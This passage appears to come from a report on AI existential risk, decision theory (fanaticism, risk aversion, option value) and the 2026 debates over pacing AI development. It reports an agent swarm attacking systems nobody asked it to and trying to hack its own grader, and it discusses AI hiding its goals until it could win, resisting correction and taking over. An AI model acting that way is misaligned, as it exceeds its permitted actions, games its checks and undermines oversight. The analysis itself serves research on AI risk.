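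- ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has a future at all;
- making human-controlled futures better;
- making AI-controlled futures better;
- making human-controlled futures more likely.

Work to prevent AI takeover mainly serves the last aim. MacAskill and Trammell take the third seriously, and want researchers to choose goals for AI that would still produce a decent future if control failed and the AI took power. How much this could achieve depends partly on whether AI systems can have experiences. MacAskill is at least 80% confident that a world run by AI would contain many conscious AI systems. Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a global moratorium on AI development, expected a single system that was not conscious and valued nothing humans value.

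If control succeeds, the values given to AI still matter, because people may rely on its advice when they make permanent decisions. An AI that flatters its users could help them lock in their mistakes, whereas one that argues well could help them notice some. MacAskill wants advanced AI both to have good, reflective values and to accept correction, but these aims can conflict. An AI with firm values might refuse to help a dictator, but it might also resist correction if those values turned out to be wrong. A contributor to the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* proposed research on making such systems safer, so that people would give up less safety to get the benefit.

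Alignment in the narrow sense does little to stop people from misusing AI to seize power, since machines that obey illegal orders might replace the soldiers and officials who would refuse them. MacAskill and Trammell note that many people worry about autocracy but very few work on preventing AI-enabled military coups. The case for this work does not depend much on concern for the far future. Moorhouse says that longtermism rarely decides his priorities at Forethought, because the same events could matter enormously within our lifetimes.

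People could also postpone lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. Rules on the legal rights of digital minds could start out temporary too.

Tyler John, a philanthropic adviser at the symposium, described trajectory changes as "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, a view he himself called cynical and oversimplified. MacAskill's answer is to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself toward a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions after careful thought. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one now would be a great mistake.

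Viatopia avoids imposing one group's idea of paradise, but it doesn't entirely remove the problem of power, because someone still has to decide which views are considered and when deliberation has gone on long enough.

### Objections from people who put survival first

The 10% figure for F is a judgment about futures that nobody can observe. In the 2026 thread, one commenter was about as pessimistic as MacAskill but reluctant to give a number. Researchers can at least inform arguments about S by testing how AI systems behave. To estimate F, they would need to know what future people will want and which of those wants are good. An error in F matters because, with S at 0.8, the ratio is 36 if F is 10% but about 9 if F is 30%.

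High estimates of risk narrow the gap further. Colbourn put the chance of a misaligned superintelligence destroying all life on Earth this century at about 90% unless there is an enforced global moratorium. That would make S about 0.1. If F is also 0.1, the two problems are equally large, so his estimate alone does not put survival first on scale. But he believes the danger is close, which would leave little time for work on values and institutions to have any effect. He also complained that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that aligning superintelligence is possible. John replied that he sees "a large minority chance" of success this century. Someone who sees no chance of success should want to prevent superintelligence first and worry about its values only if that belief changes.

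Survival also comes first in time, since nobody can improve a future after extinction. This supports doing the most urgent work first, but some chances to improve the future may disappear before the danger of AI takeover has passed. For example, a government or company that already has money, staff and weapons might be able to seize power using AI that isn't capable enough to seize it alone.

Perhaps later generations, helped by better AI, could handle these questions more easily. Contributors to the thread debated this while discussing when to pause AI development. One guessed that a pause could do ten times as much for the quality of the future if it came once AI could help, and preferred an international pause in two years to an immediate one. Another replied that AI may improve more slowly at philosophy and long-range strategy than at coding or science, because developers train it on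 tasks where feedback is quick and easy to get. By the later pause, AI might be better at making bad arguments sound convincing than at finding good ones. On that view, an early pause could be used to fix the problem and could make later pauses easier. The first contributor worried that a pause with no visible results would make people less willing to try again.

People who care mainly about those who will exist anyway may still put the quality of the future ahead of survival. Michael St. Jules, an independent researcher at the symposium, wants to make people happy but sees no benefit in creating happy people. Preventing extinction would save the billions alive today, but he puts the quality of their descendants' lives first because he thinks there could be vastly more descendants to help if humanity survives. MacAskill objected that almost anything people do now will change who is born later,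 so the people who would otherwise have existed would not be there to benefit from a better future. St. Jules answered that, on some versions of his view, it is still better for a person with a good life to exist than for a different person with a worse one.

It is unclear how much the dispute should change anyone's work. The forum user jackva objected to the debate week because he thought few projects predictably improve either survival or quality without affecting the other. He also feared that publicly weighing extinction against a less than ideal future would alienate potential allies. At the symposium, another user, OscarD, found it surprisingly hard to name projects whose priority would depend on the answer. He thought a slower and wiser transition to superintelligence, for example, would make both extinction and dictatorship less likely. But he did think that research on controlling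 untrusted AI would look better to someone focused on extinction, and work on the rights of digital minds to someone focused on quality.

The two goals could conflict more seriously over who builds superintelligence. Competition limits how long any developer can pause before launch, as Bostrom found, so a project with no rivals could be more careful. It would also give very few people control of the technology. Someone who cares only about survival might welcome such a project, but someone who also cares about the quality of the future would first want to know who could remove its leaders.

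## Small probabilities of extremely good or bad outcomes

Some of the largest estimates in the debate about the future depend on outcomes that will almost certainly never happen. In Tarsney's model, a $1 million grant can do 160 billion times as much good as spending on health, but nearly all of that figure comes from assumptions with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. People can agree on every probability and value in such a calculation and still disagree about whether to act on it.

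### How rare outcomes can dominate an average

A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. Wealth has a fat tail, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average, while height has thin tails, since nobody is five times as tall as the average adult. Martin Weitzman's *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* gives the normal distribution as the main example of thin tails and the Pareto distribution as an example of fat ones.

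In a simple Pareto distribution, the chance that a disaster causes a loss of at least x is 1/x, for any x above 1. Half of all disasters cause losses below 2, and 99% cause losses below 100. If no loss can exceed a million, the average loss is about 15, and roughly 10 of that comes from the worst 1% of disasters. If the maximum is a trillion, the average is about 29. With no maximum, the average is infinite. Someone who had seen 50 of these disasters would probably have seen none of the worst 1%, and would badly underestimate the average.

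### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that a fat tail can make the expected loss from a catastrophe unlimited. This result is known as the dismal theorem, and its argument runs as follows:

- Future consumption is e^y, where y is total growth between now and then. If curvature is γ, an extra unit of consumption is worth e^(−γy), which rises exponentially as y falls.
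- If y follows a normal distribution and people know its spread, very bad values of y are so rare that the average of e^(−γy) is finite.
- In practice, people have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives y a fat tail, in which the probability of a very bad value shrinks much more slowly than e^(−γy) grows.
- The average is then infinite, so people should give up almost anything today to guarantee a little more consumption in the future.

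More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data removes the problem.

The utility function 7 − 1/c, used earlier for γ = 2, shows the same effect with simpler numbers. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1-in-1,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on, with each further tenfold drop being ten times less likely. The first possibility lowers expected utility by 0.09, the next by 0.099, and every later one by about 0.1. These losses add up without limit, and most of the total comes from disasters too unlikely for anyone to study.

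Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs both fat tails and strong risk aversion (a high γ). He also pointed out that Weitzman's own definition of a fat tail requires the average of something like e^(−γy) to be infinite. Weitzman, in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, likewise limits his argument to γ above 1. Below that, utility has a floor, so even losing everything is a limited loss.

The condition on utility is harder to accept. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death do not treat death as infinitely bad. In Jones's model, being dead counts as zero and life today counts as 6, so if nothing is worse than death, nobody can lose more than 6. With that limit, the expected loss in the example above is less than 0.07. Weitzman allowed for such a limit, based on something like the value of a statistical life, and showed that the expected loss grows without bound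 as the limit rises. So the size of the expected loss depends on how bad the end of civilization would be, which people already disagree about.

### Whether the theorem applies to AI

For someone who counts only existing people, the theorem has little bearing on AI. Extinction would be a single event with a limited loss of about eight billion lives, and no series of ever larger disasters could follow it. Researchers also have much less evidence about AI takeovers, which have never been recorded, than about natural disasters and infectious disease. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) surveys fields like these, where researchers can estimate a tail from records of past events.

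On an impersonal view, extinction could be a far greater loss, because the future it prevents might be enormous. The good outcomes then have the fat tail. In Weitzman's mathematics, if growth has the fat tail he describes, expected utility is infinitely bad when γ is above 1, because of the chance of ruin, and infinitely good when γ is below 1, because of the chance of unlimited wealth. Jones found a similar divide when he asked how much extinction risk infinite wealth could justify.

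The theorem is a poor guide to launching AI. Cutting carbon emissions is like buying insurance because the extreme outcomes are mostly bad, whereas launching a superintelligence could lead to extremely good or extremely bad outcomes. If both tails are fat enough, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and anyone can make either launching or not launching look obligatory by citing only one tail.

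### A series of good trades with a bad end

The problem arises even when all the values are finite. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is worth ten times as many years and is only 0.1% less likely to work. The person accepts, and the devil repeats the offer 50,000 times.

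| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so a person who maximizes expected years accepts every trade and almost certainly dies that night. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Beckstead and Thomas call it "recklessness".

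They prove that there are only two ways to avoid preferring the last ticket to the first. One is to be timid, which means that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for even a slight fall in probability. The other is to reject transitivity, the rule that anyone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water must also rank tea above water. Someone who considers every trade an improvement and accepts transitivity must prefer the last ticket.

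A person who rejects transitivity can say that every trade is good but the whole series is bad. However, their preferences can then be circular, so they might pay for each trade and then pay again to get the original ticket back.

Timidity looks less like common sense when the probabilities are less extreme. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person may think this is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. Now suppose a win saves 10,000 people instead, except that in 1% of wins the rescue goes slightly wrong and saves only 999. That seems much better. We can repeat this step, each time multiplying the main prize by ten and saving one person fewer when the rescue goes wrong. After 1,000 steps, a rescue that goes wrong saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. Every step was an obvious improvement, yet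 the timid person has to deny that the final raffle is better than the original.

Timidity can also make people extremely cautious at ordinary odds. Suppose years of life beyond the first ten billion add almost no value. Then a coin toss that gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails could be better than one that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails.

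Recklessness also leads to paradoxes. A St Petersburg gamble offers a one-in-two chance of 2 units of value, a one-in-four chance of 4, a one-in-eight chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person who maximizes expected value prefers a ticket for this gamble to any prize it could give. After playing, they would swap whatever they had won for a new ticket, even though the new ticket is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that the same problem arises for reckless people who use other decision rules. They also show that reckless people who believe infinite value is possible must, on very weak assumptions, prefer any chance of it to any finite good. If someone handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility across moral theories, believing there is even a small chance that recklessness is right makes them reckless.

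### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts recklessness as the least bad option. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 could either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing blissful simulated minds to exist forever in the very distant future. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is against funding the research.

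He argues that this intuition deserves little trust because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. His argument weakens the case against fanaticism, but it also weakens part of the case for it, because the feeling that each of the devil's trades is worth taking is also an intuition about a small change in probability.

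Wilkinson's stronger arguments are about what people must accept if they reject fanaticism. Whether a gamble is worth taking today may then depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, just as an upper limit on value can make it depend on distant aliens. In many cases, people must also refuse to rank two gambles the way they know they would if they learned more. *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, a later paper by Wilkinson, defends the argument from ancient Egypt against objections by Russell and Goodsell. These implications of rejecting fanaticism count against doing so, but it is also very strange to be reckless and prefer a gamble to every one of its possible prizes. The arguments make fanaticism a respectable view, but they don't give anyone a decisive reason to act on it.

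### Ignoring very small probabilities

A natural response is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently.

The basic rule fails because people can describe outcomes in more or less detail. A one-in-two chance of ten happy years is well above any threshold. But those years could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and the rule would ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and using the extremes at each end only to break ties. This avoids the problem with detail, but tiny differences in probability near the threshold still matter too much. The repaired rule ranks a gamble with a probability just below the threshold of creating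 10⁸⁰ good lives no higher than one with a probability just above it of creating a single good life.

A threshold for ignoring small probabilities also causes problems when many people contribute to the same work. Suppose someone ignores every probability below one in a million. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $100 donation to AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion, so this person would ignore its effect. But ten million such donations add up to $1 billion and lower the chance by one in 100,000, which is above the threshold. The person would therefore judge the whole campaign worth funding, but not any single donation to it.

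The person could instead apply the threshold to the probability of the catastrophe itself, which is at least 0.1% on the same figures. Each donation would then count in full. But so would any other tiny change in the chance of a sufficiently valuable future, and the threshold was meant to stop such changes from dominating decisions.

### When this matters for AI

Most decisions by governments and AI companies don't require a position on fanaticism. The ten-year example compares a 20% risk with a 10% risk, and many researchers put the danger from AI at several percent or more. Someone who ignored every probability below one in 10,000 would still have to take these risks seriously. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending $10 billion on AI safety also remains strong, because it doesn't depend on the far future.

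Fanaticism matters when the conclusion depends on the size of the far future. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, which implies 10³⁶ lives if settlement succeeds. On that estimate, even a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of success would be worth 10¹⁶ expected lives, more than a million times the number of people now alive. A developer could use this figure to defend launching an AI system that would almost certainly kill everyone, and an opponent could use a similar one to demand unlimited spending on a safety measure that would almost certainly do nothing.

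A simple check is to redo a calculation without any outcome that has less than, say, a one-in-a-million chance. If the ranking of the options stays the same, the dispute about fanaticism doesn't affect it. Thorstad's model of a single dangerous century followed by safe ones passes this check for anyone who gives that pattern a 10% chance, but Tarsney's figure of 160 billion does not.

### Risk aversion without diminishing value

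Economists often use the same number, γ, for how quickly extra wealth loses value and for how much people dislike risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak separates the two. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) explains Buchak's theory with a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species she sees. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, which is 50 on average. It seems reasonable for her to choose the certain 49, even though the hundredth species would please her as much as the first.

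Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the value of doing better, at a reduced weight. For three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the value of an option is

u₁ + R(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

If R leaves every probability unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person shrinks the probabilities, for example by raising them to a power k above 1. At k = 1.5, a 50% chance counts as 35%, so the risky reserve is worth only 35 birds.

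In the ten-year example, launching superintelligence now is worth 80 and waiting is worth 90(1 − c), where c is the share of the benefits lost through delay, so waiting is better if c is below 11%. With k = 1.5, the values become 71.6 and 85.4(1 − c), and the threshold rises to 16%. A person can therefore favor a longer delay even if they think their thousandth year of life would be as good as their next one.

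Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of caution is rational. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2020) defends it against Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who both argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. This caution also doesn't prevent fanaticism. At k = 1.5, a one-in-a-million chance gets the weight of one in a billion, but a prize a thousand times larger offsets the reduction.

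### How caution could favor extinction

Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to raise a problem for people who count all future welfare equally. He describes four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. The last column shows the weight each future gets at k = 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion very happy years for humanity | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
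| A middling future | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion years of misery | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so humanity's survival has a very high expected value. But a cautious person gives less weight to the best outcome and more to the worst, so the miserable future counts for almost five times as much as the happy one. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 raises the chances of all three other futures in proportion. Someone who maximizes expected value should make that donation, but the cautious person should instead donate to a charity that makes a painless extinction more likely.

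Pettigrew then extends this conclusion to people who are not cautious. He imagines the leader of a roped group of climbers who must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back if several of them would want to, even if most would continue. If people who choose for others should give extra weight to cautious people's preferences, and most people are cautious, then perhaps everybody should prefer extinction. He expects many readers to treat this as a sign that one of the premises is wrong, and he takes no position on which.

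The result depends heavily on the chance of the miserable future, which Pettigrew made up and set at one in ten million. At k = 1.5, the preference reverses if that chance is below about one in 24 million. Nobody can estimate the chance of a billion years of misery that precisely. His conclusion still holds under large changes in the probability of extinction, but that number matters much less in the model.

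Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue that even a very cautious person should not work toward extinction. Preventing permanent totalitarianism or factory farming is a better way to avoid a miserable future, because it makes better futures more likely instead. People also probably couldn't bring about extinction peacefully. They would have to use war, engineered diseases or a reckless race to advanced AI, and each of these could leave survivors in a worse world. For example, an AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone, which could lead to the future the cautious person fears most.

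They also reject the lesson Pettigrew draws from the climbers. The leader may have a duty to turn back because climbing would expose people to serious harm without their consent, whatever their general attitude to risk. On this view, a doctor may still perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it. Häggström's demand for majority consent before anyone launches superintelligence fits this view better than Pettigrew's.

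Another difficulty is that present choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who could have a cautious child with an uncertain future or, later, a bold child with a safe but unexciting future. If the parent must follow the child's attitude to risk, either choice would be wrong. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds no known way to combine people's attitudes to risk that works when the population can vary and still respects those attitudes when the population is fixed.

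These replies count more strongly against the claim that everyone should prefer extinction than against the claim about people who are themselves cautious. One commenter on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, a forum version of Pettigrew's paper, accepted the claim about cautious people but rejected the one about everyone. The commenter added that attitudes to risk matter for AI strategy because they affect how bad a worthless AI-run future is compared with a miserable one.

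### Futures worse than extinction

A person can also reach Pettigrew's conclusion without being risk-averse, by giving suffering more weight than happiness. In his model, the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Survival would therefore do more harm than good in expectation if a year of extreme misery is more than about 100 times as bad as a year of extreme happiness is good.

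Lukas Gloor, who writes about risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, calls people's values downside-focused if they should mainly try to make very bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if they should mainly try to bring about a very good future or protect the chance of one. This depends partly on what a person expects to happen, so someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could still be downside-focused if they thought the future would probably be terrible. Although Gloor is more pessimistic than most about the chance of a near-perfect future, he thinks a person's values are clearly downside-focused only if that person considers preventing extreme suffering roughly 100 times, and perhaps 1,000 times, as important as creating extreme happiness.

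His example shows how much the worst outcomes can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life continues on Earth much as it does today, and a 10% chance that a civilization spreads through space and fills it with suffering. Lowering the chance of the second future by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning every future of the first kind into a paradise, which would end suffering on only one planet. A downside-focused person should therefore work on making the second future less likely, while an upside-focused person might care most about spreading the paradise through space.

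The two groups disagree most about preventing extinction from causes other than AI, such as pandemics. Upside-focused people see this as protecting an enormous good, but downside-focused people have to consider that the survivors might settle space and spread suffering. Gloor still argues that downside-focused people should not make extinction more likely, because most other people care deeply about survival and all sides can achieve more by cooperating.

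People agree more about AI alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would probably not leave the universe empty. It might run huge numbers of conscious programs as workers, or simulate whole worlds and their suffering for research, and have no reason to care how these minds felt. An aligned system that cared about suffering would avoid much of this.

An almost aligned system could be worse than one with random goals. It might create vast numbers of minds because its designers valued minds, but get the conditions for happiness wrong. It might faithfully serve people who hated some other group. A hostile AI might also threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from an AI that cared about human values. For people focused on preventing very bad outcomes, Gloor judges alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly good if researchers pay little attention to these near misses,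 and strongly good if they work hard to avoid them. He recommends building systems that people can correct, and advises against trying to give early systems a complete account of human values.

Fanaticism is harder to avoid for bad outcomes than for good ones. A person can avoid it for good outcomes by accepting that additional happiness beyond some point adds almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find a similar limit on badness much less believable, since one more miserable life seems just as bad however many there already are. But someone who limits the value of happiness and not the badness of suffering would have to treat avoiding a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of enough misery as more important than the certain survival of everyone now alive.

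## Irreversible outcomes and the value of waiting to learn

People can correct most mistakes. A government can repeal a bad law, and engineers can fix a plane's design after a crash. Extinction, or the loss of power to a hostile superintelligence, would prevent any later correction, so many people think these outcomes deserve extra weight. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) applies the same reasoning to regulation. It argues that assessors should estimate danger in advance, because evaluating AI companies after the fact is useless if a single failure is irreversible.

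Some of the extra weight on irreversible outcomes is already part of ordinary expected value, as long as the calculation includes the decisions people could make later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The owner of a forest can leave it standing and still cut it down next year, after learning more about what it is worth, but can't put it back once it is cut. Leaving it standing is therefore worth more than today's average forecast suggests, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. This extra value from keeping a choice open is called option value. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

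### Finding out before launching

Suppose a successful launch of superintelligence is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and never launching is worth 40. The true risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and nobody yet knows which.

| Choice | If the risk is 10% | If the risk is 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Find out, then decide | 90 | 40 | 65 |

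Launching now is better than never launching. But people who first learn whether launching is safe can launch if it is and refuse if it isn't, so waiting is better than launching now if the delay loses less than 15 points. Those 15 points come entirely from being able to change the decision. Adding a further penalty because catastrophe is permanent counts the same thing twice, unless there is a separate reason for the penalty.

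Real evidence would be less clear. With a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, the average falls from 65 to 57, so the test adds only 7 points. A test that is right less than 62.5% of the time adds nothing, because people should launch whatever the result. Research on a system's safety has no option value unless some finding would stop the launch.

The value of learning also depends on how good life would be without superintelligence. If we use Bostrom's lifespans and count every year equally, never launching is worth only about 3 on this scale. Even a launch with a 90% risk is worth 10, so people who accept those figures would launch whatever they learned. Someone who rates an ordinary future at 95 would refuse even a launch with a 10% risk, so the information is no use to them either. Learning is most valuable to people whose ratings fall between these two.

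### Learning while a technology spreads

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that spreads through an economy one sector at a time. The technology raises productivity but may do great damage, and society learns more about the danger over time. Some sectors that have adopted it can't go back to the old technology if the damage appears, so each adoption leaves society less able to respond.

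They find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up later, as society becomes more confident that the technology is safe. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more powerful technology offers larger benefits, but being stuck with a harmful version would also do more damage. Companies adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector helps, but generally isn't enough to achieve the best pace of adoption.

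The model suits harms such as fraud or failures in automated services better than extinction, because people have to survive a disaster to learn from it. Also, years without a disaster are reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have caused one by then. A misaligned AI that hid its goals until it could win would look safe throughout those years.

### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe people are in this situation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on its tasks, and nobody understands most of what those numbers do. Rewarding a behavior also doesn't reliably produce the intended goal. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception.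 Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence trained in this way to have strange goals that leave no room for people, and to win any conflict with humans.

They think engineers would get only one attempt. Developers can practice on systems too weak to take over, but they can't find out whether their methods work on a system that could take over until they build one. Space probes pose a similar problem, because conditions in space differ from those in the laboratory and nobody can go and fix the probe. Engineers understand probes far better than anyone understands AI, and they still lose some.

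Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment with enough time and unlimited attempts, but that failure is nearly certain with anything like present methods. They therefore want an international treaty that bans the development of superintelligence, supervises the computing power needed to build it, and allows force as a last resort against a country that builds it anyway. In practice, they are asking for a very long wait. Bostrom notes that the treaty would have no end date, but that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

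The value of waiting to learn depends largely on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that a pause would have achieved little in 2023 because, he writes, studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are close enough to the dangerous ones to be an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that researchers learn a great deal from these models and still doubt that the lessons will hold for a system able to overpower its makers.

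Someone can want a delay without being sure that Yudkowsky and Soares are right. In the example above, never launching is better than launching now only for someone who thinks the 90% figure is more than 62.5% likely to be correct. But if finding out which figure is correct had no downside, anyone with any doubt would do best to find out before deciding.

### What waiting can lose for good

Waiting also causes irreversible losses, beginning with the deaths of people who would have benefited from a launch. In the example, a delay is still worthwhile as long as it destroys less than a third of the benefits of a successful launch. At the 2.5% yearly death rate that Bostrom assumes, losing a third would take about 16 years, so even a ten-year wait would be worthwhile on a person-affecting view if it revealed the true risk, but not if people learned nothing from it.

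A temporary pause might also become permanent in practice. Bostrom worries that governments could keep extending a short moratorium, or that nobody would be willing to end it. In the example, launching now would be the better choice if the ten-year wait had more than about a one-in-three chance of becoming permanent even when the system proved safe. Someone who supports a pause for its option value should therefore care a lot about how it ends.

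Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, several of which concern who would build AI instead. Developers might move to less careful countries or work in secret. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, with less oversight and a greater danger of AI-assisted coups. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Waiting has option value only for people who control the decision. If a company waits while a rival launches, it can no longer use what it learned.

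Other entries concern politics. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Poorly written rules could burden useful products with paperwork and leave the main danger untouched. If activists warned of disaster and none came, the public might ignore the next warning. The campaign could also radicalize some supporters, or unite AI companies against safety researchers. A recession caused by the pause could make countries more hostile to one another, and the surveillance needed to enforce it could push governments toward totalitarianism.

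Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this, and some of the objections he lists are to badly designed pauses, so a better design might avoid them. He also admits that a failed campaign could do some good, for example by making safety research look like the moderate alternative and attracting funding to it.

### Why a slower pace can add risk

A pause also leaves existing systems running, so state risk accumulates while the step risk of the next system remains. Suppose a company's current model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and moving to the next model carries a 20% chance.

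- If the company moves now, the total risk is 20%.
- If it waits a year and safety does not improve, the total rises to about 25%.
- If research halves both kinds of risk over that year, the total falls to about 14%.

The company still has to take the same step after waiting, so delay alone doesn't make the step safer. With these numbers, waiting a little longer reduces the total only if research removes more than about 2% of the remaining step risk each month.

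Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use this distinction in the 2026 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* to argue that faster growth can lower total risk. If humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology, going faster shortens the time in danger, even if the risk in any one year is higher. They add that richer societies will pay more for safety, the argument from Aschenbrenner's earlier work that Thorstad disputes.

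A weakness of the argument from speed is that it treats step risk as proportional to pace, so two steps in a month are exactly twice as dangerous as one. But researchers who rush may miss warnings they would otherwise catch. Suppose that working at half the speed cuts the monthly step risk to a quarter. The work takes twice as many months, so the total step risk falls by half, even without any new safety research. Many people who want to slow down probably have something like this in mind.

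The same assumption affects Bostrom's worry that computers would keep improving during a pause and AI would advance explosively once it ended. In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because companies spend less time at the most dangerous levels. The pause could instead raise that chance if very fast progress is dangerous in itself.

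### The pacing proposals of 2026

Most of the proposals for slowing AI development that people debated in 2026 fall well short of a ban. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project then listed four options that the United States could adopt by itself:

- a temporary pause, with all computing power going to customers;
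- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies have to publish;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to do AI research;
- a limit on the existential risk each company may create, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

The forecasters like the limit on risk best, because a company could proceed whenever it had good evidence of safety. A fixed share of computing power slows everyone down, mostly at an early stage, and the forecasters would rather have the extra time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. But they fear that under a limit on risk, companies would pressure the assessors, and a malicious government could use the assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

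A limit of 1% a month is also very loose. In the AI Futures Project's example, AI goes from fully automating coding to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover. Regulation cuts this to around 40%. Three companies each at the 1% limit would together reach a risk of about 42% over 18 months and about 60% over 30. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The proposed limit, for an event that could kill everyone, is about 14,000 times as high per hour.

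The forecasters think China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so the United States could delay for up to a year without losing its lead. They expect an international agreement to allow a delay of years or even decades. They disagree about whether strict pacing should begin now, but agree that it should begin around the time AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

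In 2026, Amodei changed his mind about slowing down AI development, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, then coordinating among democracies, then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

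In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds principles for legislation. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed safe AI was possible. He rejects the view that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, since developers can change the odds.

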